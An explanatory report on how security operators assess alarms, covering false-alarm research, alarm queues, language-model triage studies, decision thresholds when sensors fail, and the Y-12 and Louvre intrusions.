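*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes a way to measure both forms of dependence. The method compares how much evidence a person needs to call something a threat when the monitor has raised an alarm and when it is silent. If the two amounts are the same, the person is ignoring the monitor.

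Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether compliance and reliance are separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both. Other researchers found that false alarms mostly affected compliance and misses mostly affected reliance, though each had some effect on the other. A pair of drone-control experiments found the two relatively independent. The safest reading is that false alarms do the wider damage, since an operator who has stopped believing a monitor's alarms may reasonably doubt that its silence means all is well.

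A setting that produces more false alarms and fewer misses can sometimes be justified, according to Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). Student pilots kept a cursor on target while an imperfect alarm warned of conflicts with approaching aircraft. Per 80 aircraft, the alarm produced 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the cursor task. However, about half the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflicting course, so even at the second setting the alarm was right 72% of the time it sounded. The result is weak evidence about a monitor that is right 4.5% of the time.

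### What frequent false alarms do to network analysts

The clearest test on a network task is *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). Its 52 volunteers, mostly recruited through computing courses and mailing lists at a university, played junior analysts. Each alarm was for a user who appeared to have logged in from two cities in less time than the journey would take, such as Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart. The volunteers had a playbook listing typical travel times and common harmless causes, such as software that disguises a user's location. They had to either escalate each alarm to a senior analyst or dismiss it.

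One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones. The other saw 7 real and 43 false, so 86% of its alarms were false. Nobody told the participants how reliable the monitor was or whether their answers were right. The researchers discarded the data of one person who failed an attention check.

| Median result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated (sensitivity) | 83% | 86% |
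| Escalations that were right (precision) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |

The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant, but those in precision and time were.

Most of the fall in precision probably came from the mix of alarms rather than from worse judgement. The second group had 43 false alarms to judge, compared with 25 for the first, and far fewer real ones. The averages for sensitivity and overall correctness imply that the first group wrongly escalated about 28% of its false alarms and the second about 23%, so the second group was no more careless. If the first group had judged the second group's alarms with the same error rates as it had on its own, its precision would have been about 31%, close to the 33% observed.

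Participants in the second group took longer per alarm (21.4 seconds, compared with 15.6 in the first), which is better evidence of a change in behaviour. The second group may have checked more carefully because they trusted the monitor less, or they may have seen too few real alarms to learn what one looks like.

The sensitivity result is reassuring but weak. With only seven real alarms, each one counts for 14 percentage points, and the group averages (78% and 69%) did suggest more misses. The task also lasted less than an hour, so it couldn't show the effect of a year of false alarms.

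### Rare threats on alarm video

Attacks on a guarded site are much rarer than one alarm in seven. In *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) tested how well people detect rarer targets at Sandia. In the first experiment, people searched for a perfect letter T among Ls in 1,000 trials, which took about two hours. A T appeared in 500, 100 or 10 of the trials, or only in the last one, depending on the group. The results broadly followed the known pattern, in which people miss a larger share of targets as they become rarer, although the results for the last trial surprised the researchers. The paper also cites academic experiments in which people found fewer than 27% of targets that appeared in 0.078% of trials.

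People can miss a target because they can't tell it from its surroundings or because they demand too much evidence before reporting it. Researchers measure the ability to tell targets apart from their surroundings with a statistic called *d*′, and the tendency to demand more or less evidence as response bias. When false alarm rates are high, analysts develop a bias towards answering "no threat". A sharper camera would make targets easier to distinguish but might not correct this bias.

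The second experiment used the same proportions with alarm video from a simulated perimeter fence. Participants saw the scene just before and after each alarm, a live view, and a map of the alarmed sector. Birds, other animals and weather caused the nuisance alarms. The researchers wanted security professionals but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff, and they had just 12 people for four conditions. The attack videos were also too easy. Response bias still shifted in the expected direction, but with so few people this is weak evidence at most. Alarm station operators probably develop the same bias, but the main evidence for this comes from the simpler laboratory task.

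These results are compatible with the network experiment. The 2023 paper cites an earlier study in which detection of malicious email suffered when 99% of the messages were harmless, and suggests that sensitivity drops only when real threats are very rare. An alarm with a predictive value of 4.5% falls between the 1% of malicious messages in the email study and the 14% of the second network group.

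Eliminating false alarms can leave operators without practice, because if only real attacks set off a site's monitor, an operator might see no alarms until the first attack. Staged intrusions can provide some practice. For networks, *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes making operators periodically review a sample of cases that the software would otherwise have handled. The paper presents this as a design requirement and doesn't test it.

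### The queue in front of the operator

Calculations of whether guards will arrive in time usually assume that the operator starts on an alarm the moment it sounds. *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization* (Bandlow, Jones and colleagues, 2016), another Sandia study, instead models alarms that arrive at random and wait in a queue until an operator is free. To account for operators' distrust of alarms, the model adds a delay of 10 seconds per alarm at moderate alarm rates and 20 seconds at high ones.

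In the model, one operator needs 45 seconds to assess an alarm and one second to switch from other work. At 60 alarms an hour, the operator is busy 77% of the time, and the model's formula gives an average wait of 76 seconds before anyone looks at an alarm. With the 10-second delay for distrust, the operator is busy 93% of the time and the average wait grows to about six and a half minutes. At 80 alarms an hour, a single operator can't keep up, even without that delay.

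At the invented site from the first section, camera images cut assessment to 20 seconds, which left 10 seconds to spare. By the same formula, a lone operator there loses those 10 seconds, on average, when about 90 alarms arrive per hour.

In the model, adding sensors or making them more sensitive at first improves the chance of interrupting the intruder. With only one or two operators, further increases lower that chance, because the extra nuisance alarms delay the response to the real one. At the highest sensitivity, a single operator's chance drops to zero. Three or more operators cope with the extra alarms, and distrust makes no difference to their performance. Bandlow and colleagues conclude that evaluations that leave out the operator's behaviour are too optimistic.

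The researchers had no data from real operators, so the model's times and alarm rates are notional. The model therefore shows how the failure happens but not how common it is. It also assumes that alarms are independent and that operators take them in the order they arrive. Real alarms come in bursts, for example when wind shakes a whole fence, and that makes queues worse, but a console that puts the most suspicious alarm first could help considerably.

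### When a language model gives the operator its opinion

Language models can shorten the queue by closing false alarms. In Canale's simulation, the models that missed 31% to 44% of the attacks shown to them also removed about 90% of the false alarms. A filter with these rates would have the following effect on the 209 alarms in the example.

| | Alarms left | Real ones | Predictive value | Intrusions missed, of 10 |
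|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 209 | 9.5 | 4.5% | 0.5 |
| Filter that loses 31% of attacks | 27 | 6.6 | 25% | 3.4 |
| Filter that loses 44% of attacks | 25 | 5.3 | 21% | 4.7 |

The filter makes the operator's work much easier and raises the predictive value about fivefold, but the system also misses seven to nine times as many intrusions. A manager who judges the filter only by predictive value would consider it a success and overlook the additional missed intrusions.

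With such a filter, the operators' main risk moves from compliance to reliance. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres. The interviewees described their worries shifting from false alarms towards attacks that people miss because they depend too much on a language model.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured this effect in a randomised trial at Microsoft. Each of 167 professional analysts classified 25 reported emails as malicious or not. One group saw the verdict and explanation of Microsoft's AI agent, and a control group worked without it. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and attached a plausible justification to each.

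When the agent wrongly labeled an email malicious, the aided analysts accepted the mistake 54% of the time. The control group misjudged the same emails 48% of the time, which is not a significant difference. When the agent wrongly labeled a malicious email harmless, the aided analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. In Meyer's terms, the agent barely changed compliance but greatly increased reliance.

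Some of that reliance was reasonable. Bono had told the aided group that "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, and its members agreed more often with the correct ones too (86%, against 65% in the control group). If the agent called 20 emails harmless and was wrong about one, the aided analysts would, on average, get about four more harmless emails right than the control group and miss 0.29 more malicious ones. The trial scored a missed attack as four times as bad as a false alarm, and at that ratio the verdicts helped overall. If a miss is more than about 14 times as bad, the analysts would have done better without seeing them.

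Bono concludes instead that people may as well skip reviewing the emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with it anyway. But the control group caught 83% of the malicious emails among them. Analysts might catch more of these emails if they saw the agent's verdict only after making a first judgement, although the trial didn't test this.

In daily work, analysts judge a model's output for themselves. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI assistant that six experienced analysts used on 108 tickets in a university's security centre. The analysts kept at least part of its text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. They hardly used it until it attached screenshots of its sources, which let them check a claim without repeating the search.

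The disagreements were often about base rates. The assistant labeled 40 alarms uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 were for tunnels from a computer on the network to an outside service, which look suspicious in general but are ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no way to look it up. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so it is unknown whether the analysts were right every time.

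A confident tone can also sway people more than it should. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 24 non-experts judge network records, first alone and then with GPT-4. The share of intrusions they found rose from 59% to 75%, though some of the gain may come from having practised alone first. The model led them to correct a mistake in 14 cases and to abandon a right answer in 5, and they ignored good advice in 6. In a companion task with emails, people followed the model's advice more often when its wording was definite.

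The form of the explanation may also affect how accurately people judge an alarm. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four kinds of explanation on 24 people, half of them security analysts. Accuracy was 65% when participants saw only a confidence level and 71% when they saw a short written rationale, which novices tended to trust too much. It rose to 78% when the screen showed what would have changed the verdict, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. Showing both the confidence level and the rationale gave 82%. Each person judged only four alarms per format, so the ranking is tentative.

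### How to assess an alarm

The operator should first consider how often this type of alarm, from this place, has turned out to be real. An alarm from a fence sensor that trips in every storm is usually less credible than one from a vault sensor that has been silent for a year. The operator then looks for evidence that helps distinguish an intruder from the most likely harmless cause. A cut fence is strong evidence of an intruder because animals and weather rarely cut fences, while a bush moving on camera is weak evidence because either the wind or a person behind it could be moving it.

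Evidence is most useful when it is independent of the alarm, as with two monitors that make different mistakes. If a second fence sensor were as good as the monitor in the example and truly independent, its alarm would raise the probability of an intrusion from 4.5% to 69%. The second alarm would add nothing if the same wind always shook both sensors.

Here is how an operator might work through an alarm about an unusual login. The likelihood ratios are invented.

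| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm itself | 47.5 | 4.5% |
| A second program flags the same login record | 1 | 4.5% |
| The account opens payroll files it has never used | 10 | 32% |
| The employee, reached by phone, denies logging in | 50 | 96% |

If the employee had instead confirmed the login, and that answer were 50 times more likely without an intruder than with one, the probability of an intrusion would have dropped to about 1%. The operator should call the employee on a number from the staff directory, because an intruder in the account can answer messages sent to it.

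A search that finds nothing needs more care. Suppose a camera would show an intruder 60% of the time. An empty picture then lowers the probability only from 4.5% to 1.9%. If the camera points the wrong way, the picture changes nothing. Before treating an empty result as reassurance, the operator should ask whether this search would have found an intruder who was there. (If the equipment may be faulty, the answer is harder still, and a later section deals with that.)

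Language models often skip this question. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of organising a model's investigation on the same 1,247 alarms, 225 of them from an attack. Each approach missed at least 40% of the attack alarms. When the searches found nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alarms.

Models that were asked to review their own decisions introduced more errors than they corrected. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The models mostly reinterpreted the evidence they already had. This suggests that a review should bring in new evidence or a person who hasn't yet formed a view. Because the finding concerns models, it is only a reason to suspect that the same is true of a tired operator.

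Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one model proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alarm than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alarms. That figure makes the design look more effective than it is, because 220 of the 225 attack alarms came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in this sample. Escalating only the alarms from those two rules would have missed 2.2%. It still makes sense for people to require stronger evidence for dismissal, because a dismissed alarm may get no further review.

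A guard at the scene can supply evidence the console lacks, but the operator can easily bias what the guard looks for by suggesting a cause, such as "probably the foxes again." It is better to give the location and sensor type and ask what is there, including any damage to the fence or marks on the ground, since an intruder may have left by then. If further assessment would leave the guard too little time to get there, the operator should send the guard first and continue assessing.

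### Is it rational to ignore frequent alarms?

Operators who ignore a noisy sensor are often using their limited time well. Suppose they can check only 100 of the 209 alarms, and 150 of the 209 come from two windy stretches of fence, where only one alarm is real. If they check the other 59 first, they find 8.5 of the 9.5 detected intrusions and still have time to check 41 alarms from the windy stretches. If they picked 100 alarms at random, they would find only about 4.5 intrusions.

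People tend to respond less sensibly. The 2023 paper summarises experiments in which operators who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to roughly that share of alarms. If 4.5% of alarms were right, an operator with this habit would check nine or ten and, without a good way of choosing which, find less than half an intrusion on average. Operators who cannot verify alarms tend to respond to all of them or none.

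Even when operators have time to check an alarm, ignoring it can be rational if checking costs more than the expected loss. If a check costs 2 and a missed intrusion costs 100,000, the break-even point is one real alarm in 50,000. Few operators could know that a sensor's alarms are real so rarely. Even if the last 300 alarms were all false, the share of real ones could still be as high as 1%, because a run of 300 false alarms would then happen about 5% of the time. At 1%, ignoring an alarm saves 2 but loses 1,000 on average. Operators who stop checking also stop learning whether any of the alarms were real.

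The operator has to put effort into checking each alarm, but the organisation usually bears most of the loss if the operator ignores a real intrusion.

The arithmetic also holds only if intruders arrive at the same low rate whatever the operators do. An intruder who learns that nobody checks the windy stretch will climb there, and the alarm's past record is then no guide to whether tonight's alarm is real. An intruder can also create a record of false alarms by shaking the fence every evening for two weeks. Frequent nuisance alarms had already weakened the response to alarms at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site, before protesters cut through its fences in 2012. If a sensor gives too many false alarms to check, the operator should report it, so that someone can repair it, replace it or post a guard there before an intruder learns that its alarms go unchecked.

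## Deciding whether to raise the alarm when the system is degraded

On most nights, something in a large security system is broken or switched off. Suppose a guard hears a noise behind the fence and radios the operator, whose screen shows no alert there. The lack of an alert is reassuring only if the sensor on that stretch works, since a broken sensor wouldn't send one either. The operator still has to decide whether to raise the alarm, which means starting the full response, such as a lockdown or a call to the police.

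### What a fault does to alarms and to silence

A system is degraded when parts of it are broken, switched off, overloaded or no longer trustworthy. These faults have different effects.

| Fault | What an alarm means | What silence means |
|---|---|---|
| Dead sensor | There are no alarms | Nothing |
| Working sensor, no camera | As much as before, but nobody can check it from the console | As much as before |
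| Overloaded queue | Something happened some minutes ago | Perhaps only that nobody has read the alarm yet |
| Lost communications | The operator may know but be unable to tell anyone | A guard may be safe, out of range or hurt |
| Possible tampering | Perhaps a decoy | Perhaps the intruder's doing |

A dead sensor is equally silent with or without an intruder, so its silence is no evidence either way. The difficulty is knowing that it is dead. Many control panels supervise their sensors, which means regularly checking that each one is still connected. Security Sales & Integration's *False Sense of Security Results in Murder* describes a home alarm system with no supervision on any of its zones. An intruder came in through an alarmed screen that was bypassed and inert, and killed the woman who lived there. (The account draws on the expert witness for her family, who blamed the alarm company.)

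A sensor can be connected and still detect nothing, for example because a snowdrift is blocking it. One way to catch this is to treat ordinary activity as a test. The patent *Intruder detection system with programmable countdown timer for self-supervision* describes a timer that produces a "trouble" signal if nothing has set off a sensor for a chosen period, such as 8 or 32 days. Nuisance alarms can also serve as the test. Suppose a fence sensor averages two a day and has been quiet for three days. If nuisance alarms come at random, a working sensor would be quiet that long only about 0.25% of the time. If the chance that the sensor was dead was 1% before the quiet period, it is now about 80%.

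People also switch alarms off, often because there are too many. *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018) gives two examples from outside security. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, a gas alarm system had been in "inhibited" mode for a year so that false alarms would not wake the crew. At Massachusetts General Hospital, a heart patient died in 2010 after someone unknown had turned off the volume on a bedside alarm, though investigators put more weight on the nurses' desensitisation to the alarms that did sound than on the silenced one.

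When only the camera is missing, the sensor detects intruders as well as before, but the operator loses a quick way to dismiss an alarm. Suppose a sensor catches 90% of intruders and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, at a place where the probability of an intrusion is 0.1%. An alarm raises that probability to 1.8%. If a camera that would show 90% of intruders then shows nobody, the probability falls to 0.2%. Without the camera, it stays at 1.8% until a guard gets there.

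When the alarm queue is overloaded, the operator's answers are out of date. In Bandlow and colleagues' model, an alarm could wait more than six minutes for a lone operator. If a guard asks whether anything has happened at the north fence, "no" may only mean that the operator hasn't reached that alarm yet.

When communications fail, the operator also has to interpret silence from people. Two former alarm station operators interviewed for *Portable Intrusion Detection System Alarm Station Operator Interface Improvements* (Speed, 2019) said they would look for signs such as the time since the last radio transmission, a missing "Roger", evidence of jamming and proof of who is speaking. *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 73.55) requires American nuclear power plants to have a radio link to the police in addition to the telephone, and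 to test that link every day.

Tampering is the worst case because the intruder may control what the operator sees. Speed's report notes that an attacker may be trying to hide the attack from the operator. Under 10 CFR 73.55, a plant that detects tampering must start its response without waiting for a sensor to confirm that someone is there.

### The threshold

Let *F* be the cost of raising the alarm when nobody is there, *M* the cost of not raising it when somebody is, and *p* the probability of an intrusion. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not raising it has an expected cost of *pM*. The operator should raise the alarm if

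(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The rule for deciding whether to act or ask first has the same form, but a wrongful action replaces the false alarm, and the harm done during a review replaces the missed intrusion.

If *M* is 200 times *F*, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. At that threshold, there is no intruder in 200 of every 201 responses, and the harm prevented by stopping the one intruder equals the harm caused by the 200 unnecessary responses.

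Both *F* and *M* are easy to get wrong. *F* should include the damage to later responses, since police who have visited a warehouse three times for nothing may be slower the fourth time. *M* should include only the harm that a response could still prevent. If the guards can't arrive before the intruder leaves, raising the alarm prevents little harm, even if the target is valuable.

The operator can then take the decision in this order:

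1. Start with the odds of an intrusion at this place on an ordinary night.
2. Multiply them by the likelihood ratio of whatever somebody has noticed.
3. Multiply again for each silent sensor, but only if it covers the intruder's likely route and is known to work.
4. If something has stopped working tonight, ask whether an intruder could have caused it.
5. Compare the result with the threshold. If it is close, look for a quick check that still leaves time to respond.

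### A noise by the fence

Suppose the odds of an intrusion are 1 to 999, and a guard hears a noise that is 20 times more likely if there is an intruder than if there isn't. The noise raises the odds to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. The sensor on that stretch, described above as having 90% detection and 5% false alarms, has stayed silent. Suppose also that *M* is 200 times *F*.

| State of the sensor | Chance of silence with an intruder | Chance of silence without one | Probability of an intrusion | Decision |
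|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 10% | 95% | 0.2% | Keep watching |
| Dead | 100% | 100% | 2.0% | Raise the alarm |
| As likely dead as working | 55% | 97.5% | 1.1% | Raise the alarm |

In all three cases, the guard hears the same noise and the operator sees the same blank screen. The decision changes only because the state of the sensor differs.

The third row is the common case in practice. With these figures, the operator should raise the alarm once the chance that the sensor is dead exceeds about 15%, so a 50% chance is more than enough.

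This gives a way to decide how often to test. Suppose a sensor of this type fails without warning once in 250 nights on average. A week after a successful test, the chance that it has failed is about 3%, so the operator can still treat its silence as a reason to stand down. After six weeks without a test or a nuisance alarm, the chance passes 15%, which is too high for the operator to keep doing so.

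The calculation assumes that hearing the noise doesn't change how likely the sensor is to trip, either when an intruder is there or when none is. A clumsy intruder, however, is more likely both to make a noise and to trip the sensor, which makes the sensor's silence more reassuring than the table suggests. Silence is less reassuring if an intruder may come over the roof, making a noise without going near the sensor. If half of the intruders who would make this noise take such a route, the silence of a working sensor lowers the probability of an intruder only to 1.1%, and the operator should raise the alarm, just as when the sensor may be dead.

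### When the outage may be part of the attack

The third row of the table also assumes that the sensor is equally likely to be dead whether or not an intruder is present, which is wrong if intruders disable sensors.

Suppose one intruder in ten would disable this sensor first, and the sensor fails by itself on one night in 250. An outage that begins tonight is then 25 times more likely if there is an intruder than if there isn't. The outage alone raises the probability of an intrusion from 0.1% to 2.4%, which is well above the threshold. If the guard also hears the noise, the probability rises to 33%.

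An outage carries this much weight only if it is new and unexplained. If a technician unplugged the sensor for repairs, the outage is not evidence of an intrusion. A storm can cause both the outage and the noise, so on a windy night, multiplying the likelihood ratios for the two overstates the danger.

A single sensor fault is also weaker evidence of an intrusion on a larger site. With 300 sensors that each fail on one night in 250, at least one fails by chance on 70% of nights. A fault somewhere on such a site is therefore very weak evidence, but it means more if it occurs where a guard has just heard something.

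Monitoring software reports regularly from each computer on a network. If a laptop stops reporting at six in the evening, its owner has probably closed it and gone home. A server that stops reporting is more suspicious because it normally runs all night, and an intruder who controls it has reason to stop the monitoring software first. The operator should check the list of planned maintenance, then look for the server's traffic in a record that an intruder on the server can't alter, such as the log of a separate firewall.

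The start of an old outage is no longer evidence of an attack, but an intruder who knows that a camera has been dark for a week may choose that route. The prior probability of an intrusion there is therefore higher than usual. The intruders at Y-12 in 2012 and at the Louvre in 2025 both got past equipment that was already failing.

### Why several faults need one judgement

Sites usually log faults one at a time, and each may look tolerable by itself. At the hypothetical site, when camera images speed up assessment, the fence sensor (80%) and the inner sensor (90%) together give a 98% chance of detecting the intruder in time.

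| What has failed | Chance of timely detection |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| Fence sensor | 90% |
| Camera images | 80% |
| Both | 0% |

Without the camera images, assessment is slow again and the inner sensor trips too late to help. If the fence sensor has also failed, no sensor will trip in time. Two technicians who each assessed only one of these faults could honestly report losses of 8 and 18 percentage points.

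Operators also need to judge faults together as evidence. Two neighbouring sensors that each fail on one night in 250 would both fail on the same night only once in 62,500, if the failures were independent. If one intruder in 20 would disable both, the double outage is about 3,000 times likelier with an intruder, and the probability of an intrusion rises to 76%. But the sensors may share a power supply that fails on one night in 500. The double outage is then only about 25 times likelier with an intruder, and the probability is 2.4%. The operator should therefore find out what the sensors have in common before treating two outages as two pieces of evidence. Both probabilities are above the threshold, but only the higher one justifies telling the guards to expect someone.

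Temporary substitutes can also overlap. If the log lists "guard to patrol" for each of three dead cameras, somebody should check whether the same guard has been assigned to all of them.

### Looking before raising the alarm

The threshold assumes that the operator has only two choices. Usually there is a third, such as sending one guard to look.

Let *F* be 1 and *M* be 200 again. Suppose sending a guard costs 0.2, the guard finds nine intruders in ten, and the delay costs a tenth of *M* when the guard finds one. The expected cost of looking first is then 0.2 + 38*p*. This is lower than the cost of only watching when *p* is above 0.12%, and lower than the cost of raising the alarm at once when *p* is below about 2.1%. All three cases by the fence fall in that range, though with a dead sensor the advantage is tiny (0.95 against 0.98).

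If the check is slower and the delay causes a loss of half of *M*, sending a guard first is best only between about 0.2% and 0.7%, and the three original decisions don't change. The guard who heard the noise might be able to look within 20 seconds. A guard who needs 180 seconds to cross the site would use up most of the 240 seconds that the barriers provide, and the full response would start too late.

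Locking one zone can give operators time to check for an intruder before deciding whether to raise the alarm. If a door holds the intruder for another minute, the delay from checking is less risky. Locking a door by mistake does little harm as long as people can still get out.

Asking a second operator is the easiest step, but it helps only if that person can see or knows something the first doesn't. American nuclear power plants must staff two alarm stations at all times. An operator in one can't change the status of a sensor without the knowledge and agreement of the operator in the other, so the second operator may know why a sensor is off. The first operator should also set a time limit, say 20 seconds, and act when it runs out.

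### Standing in for broken equipment

A compensatory measure is a temporary substitute for broken security equipment, such as a guard posted where a camera has failed. It restores some of the lost protection, so the operator makes fewer decisions with incomplete information.

10 CFR 73.55 requires a nuclear plant to identify measures that compensate for broken equipment, along with the criteria for using them. The measures must give protection equivalent to what the equipment provided, and the plant must put them in place within the time limits in its security plans.

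Equivalence is a demanding standard. Suppose an intruder needs two minutes to cross a stretch of fence where the sensor, which detected 80% of intruders, has failed. A guard who passes every ten minutes and notices anyone in view would detect about 20% of intruders, and fewer if intruders time their crossing to avoid the patrol. At the invented site, the sensor's failure lowers the chance of timely detection from 98% to 90%, and the patrol raises it only to 92%. Matching the sensor would take a pass every two and a half minutes. Posting the guard there permanently is simpler, but the guard may have to come from the response team, which weakens the site elsewhere.

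A network team can apply the same standard. If the monitor on a payroll server fails, having someone read the server's logs every morning isn't equivalent to having a program read them every second. Blocking the server's outgoing connections until the monitor works again may come closer, because it limits what an undetected intruder could take.

The regulation requires a plant to take compensatory measures as soon as it suspects that a key, password or other access device has been compromised. Separately, it allows the plant to suspend security measures in an emergency to protect public safety, or in severe weather to protect its guards. A licensed senior reactor operator must approve the suspension, and the plant must restore the measures as soon as conditions permit.

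These rules may change. In June 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed loosening many of its detailed security requirements. The proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (NRC, 2026), keeps the three conditions almost word for word. It would drop the requirement to test each intrusion alarm at least every seven days and let nuclear plants set their own intervals. Alarm devices would still have to check themselves, and the system would still have to report its failures automatically.

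*US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the proposal as a whole would let owners dramatically weaken their protection. The NRC expects the broader performance requirements to maintain security. The effect of the changes to testing depends on the intervals that plants choose. Self-checks can find a cut cable but may miss a sensor that points the wrong way, so a plant that tested every two months could leave operators unsure whether the absence of an alarm means there is no intruder.

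As of 16 July 2026, the proposal had not taken effect, and the Code of Federal Regulations still required the seven-day test. The NRC was accepting comments until 27 July.

The proposal adds that compensatory measures could not replace timely repair at sites, other than power reactors, that hold nuclear material of moderate strategic significance. Such a rule would be useful anywhere, because posting a guard makes the fault less urgent, and the guard can easily become permanent.

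### Turning the threshold into written triggers

An obvious objection is that operators won't multiply odds while an intruder may be climbing the fence. Speed's interviews support this objection. They produced 85 pieces of information linked to the operator's goals, and one of the two experts gave 78 of them one of the top two importance ratings on a five-point scale, which is too many to weigh in a minute. The inputs are also uncertain. Dillon and colleagues note that testing can usually show how often an alarm system reacts, but that the probabilities of human behaviour are harder to estimate. Nobody has measured how much more likely a noise is when an intruder is present.

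Planners can do the calculation beforehand and give operators a list of triggers. Rough estimates are often good enough. The three decisions at the fence stay the same if the noise is anywhere from 9 to 47 times more likely with an intruder than without one, so a planner doesn't need to choose between estimates of 15 and 30. The decisions also stay the same if *M* is anywhere from about 90 to 470 times *F*.

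Nuclear plants already use written triggers for declaring an emergency. The NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* describes them as predetermined, site-specific and observable, and each places the plant in one of four classes of emergency. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, summarises changes in the latest revision of the industry's scheme, which the NRC has since added to its list of acceptable guidance (NEI, 2024). The changes offer several lessons for security.

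- A trigger has to be something staff can check in time. The revision removed one that depended on samples of released liquid, because taking them to a laboratory could last hours and the staff have 15 minutes to assess the situation.
- Losing an instrument can be a trigger in itself. In a shut-down reactor, a prolonged loss of the water-level reading can lead to an Alert, the second-lowest class.
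- Better evidence overrides a precalculated number. Some radiation triggers assume typical weather, and staff should stop using them once they have a dose calculation based on actual conditions.
- Triggers for minor events can go. The revision dropped several because the plant could handle them without declaring an emergency.

A list for the invented site might begin like this:

| What the operator knows | What to do |
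|---|---|
| Unexplained noise, and the sensor there passed a test this week | Keep watching, and send a guard who can look within a minute |
| Unexplained noise, and the sensor there is dead or nobody knows its state | Raise the alarm |
| Two neighbouring sensors drop out and no maintenance is planned | Raise the alarm |
| An alarm has waited 60 seconds without assessment | Send the nearest guard |
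| A guard misses a radio check and doesn't answer on a second channel within a minute | Assume the guard is in danger and raise the alarm |

Several rows are default rules for when nobody can tell what is happening. The most important default is to treat a sensor in an unknown state as dead, because a 15% chance that it is dead is enough to change the decision. The time limits also matter, because without them an operator waiting for certainty can wait until the intruder has left.

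Written triggers don't remove all judgement, since someone still has to decide whether a noise is "unexplained". They also fail in cases the planners didn't imagine, so the list should let an operator raise the alarm when no listed trigger applies. The reply to the objection therefore works well for common faults but less well for an attack unlike anything on the list.

The defaults also depend on the site. At a shop where a missed burglary costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for raising the alarm is 9%. The chance of an intruder, given the same noise beside the same dead sensor, is still 2%, so the owner can reasonably go back to sleep and fix the sensor in the morning.

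## Two intrusions past failing equipment: Y-12 in 2012 and the Louvre in 2025

On 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through the fences around a store of highly enriched uranium in Tennessee. On 19 October 2025, thieves took French crown jewels from the Louvre in Paris while visitors were in the building. Alarms sounded both times, but some of the equipment people needed to see what had set them off was broken or out of date, and somebody at each site had known that for months or years.

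### What was already broken at Y-12

Y-12 processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. The main public account of the intrusion is *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), which the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General published a month later.

A fixed camera covering the place where the protesters got in had been out of service for about six months. The Department of Energy required repairs of critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, but Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant" instead of "critical", so repairs could wait. At least one other nuclear weapons site, the Pantex plant in Texas, rated its cameras critical.

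Another device near the fences still sent a signal but had lost a feature, which the Inspector General does not name but thinks would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Nobody knew how long the feature had been out, because testers checked only that each device produced a "feed".

Managers received a daily list of degraded equipment but never assessed the combined effect of the faults in any one area. The usual compensatory measure for a broken camera was to send an officer to look whenever an alarm sounded there. Federal officials told the inquiry that they had no power to press for a repair once the contractor had recorded the fault and named a compensatory measure. One added that cost could make such a measure permanent.

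The officers on duty knew less about the equipment failures than the managers did. Nobody told them at the start of a shift which equipment wasn't working, so they often found out when they tried to use it during an alarm.

### The night of 28 July 2012

The Inspector General gives the order of events but no clock times.

When the protesters cut the outermost fence and entered the zone behind it, several alarms went off. The guard force knew about them immediately, but nobody promptly sent a guard to look.

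An officer posted inside the uranium building, right beside the point of entry, checked the zone with a movable camera. The camera showed two of the protesters, who were already through the first fence and cutting the next one, but the officer didn't notice them. The rules allowed only fixed cameras for this job, or movable ones locked in position, partly because an intruder can see where a movable camera is pointing and stay out of its view. Guard force officials believed that movable cameras were acceptable.

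At about the same time, a second officer silenced a local alarm without looking out through the gun port or the viewing glass.

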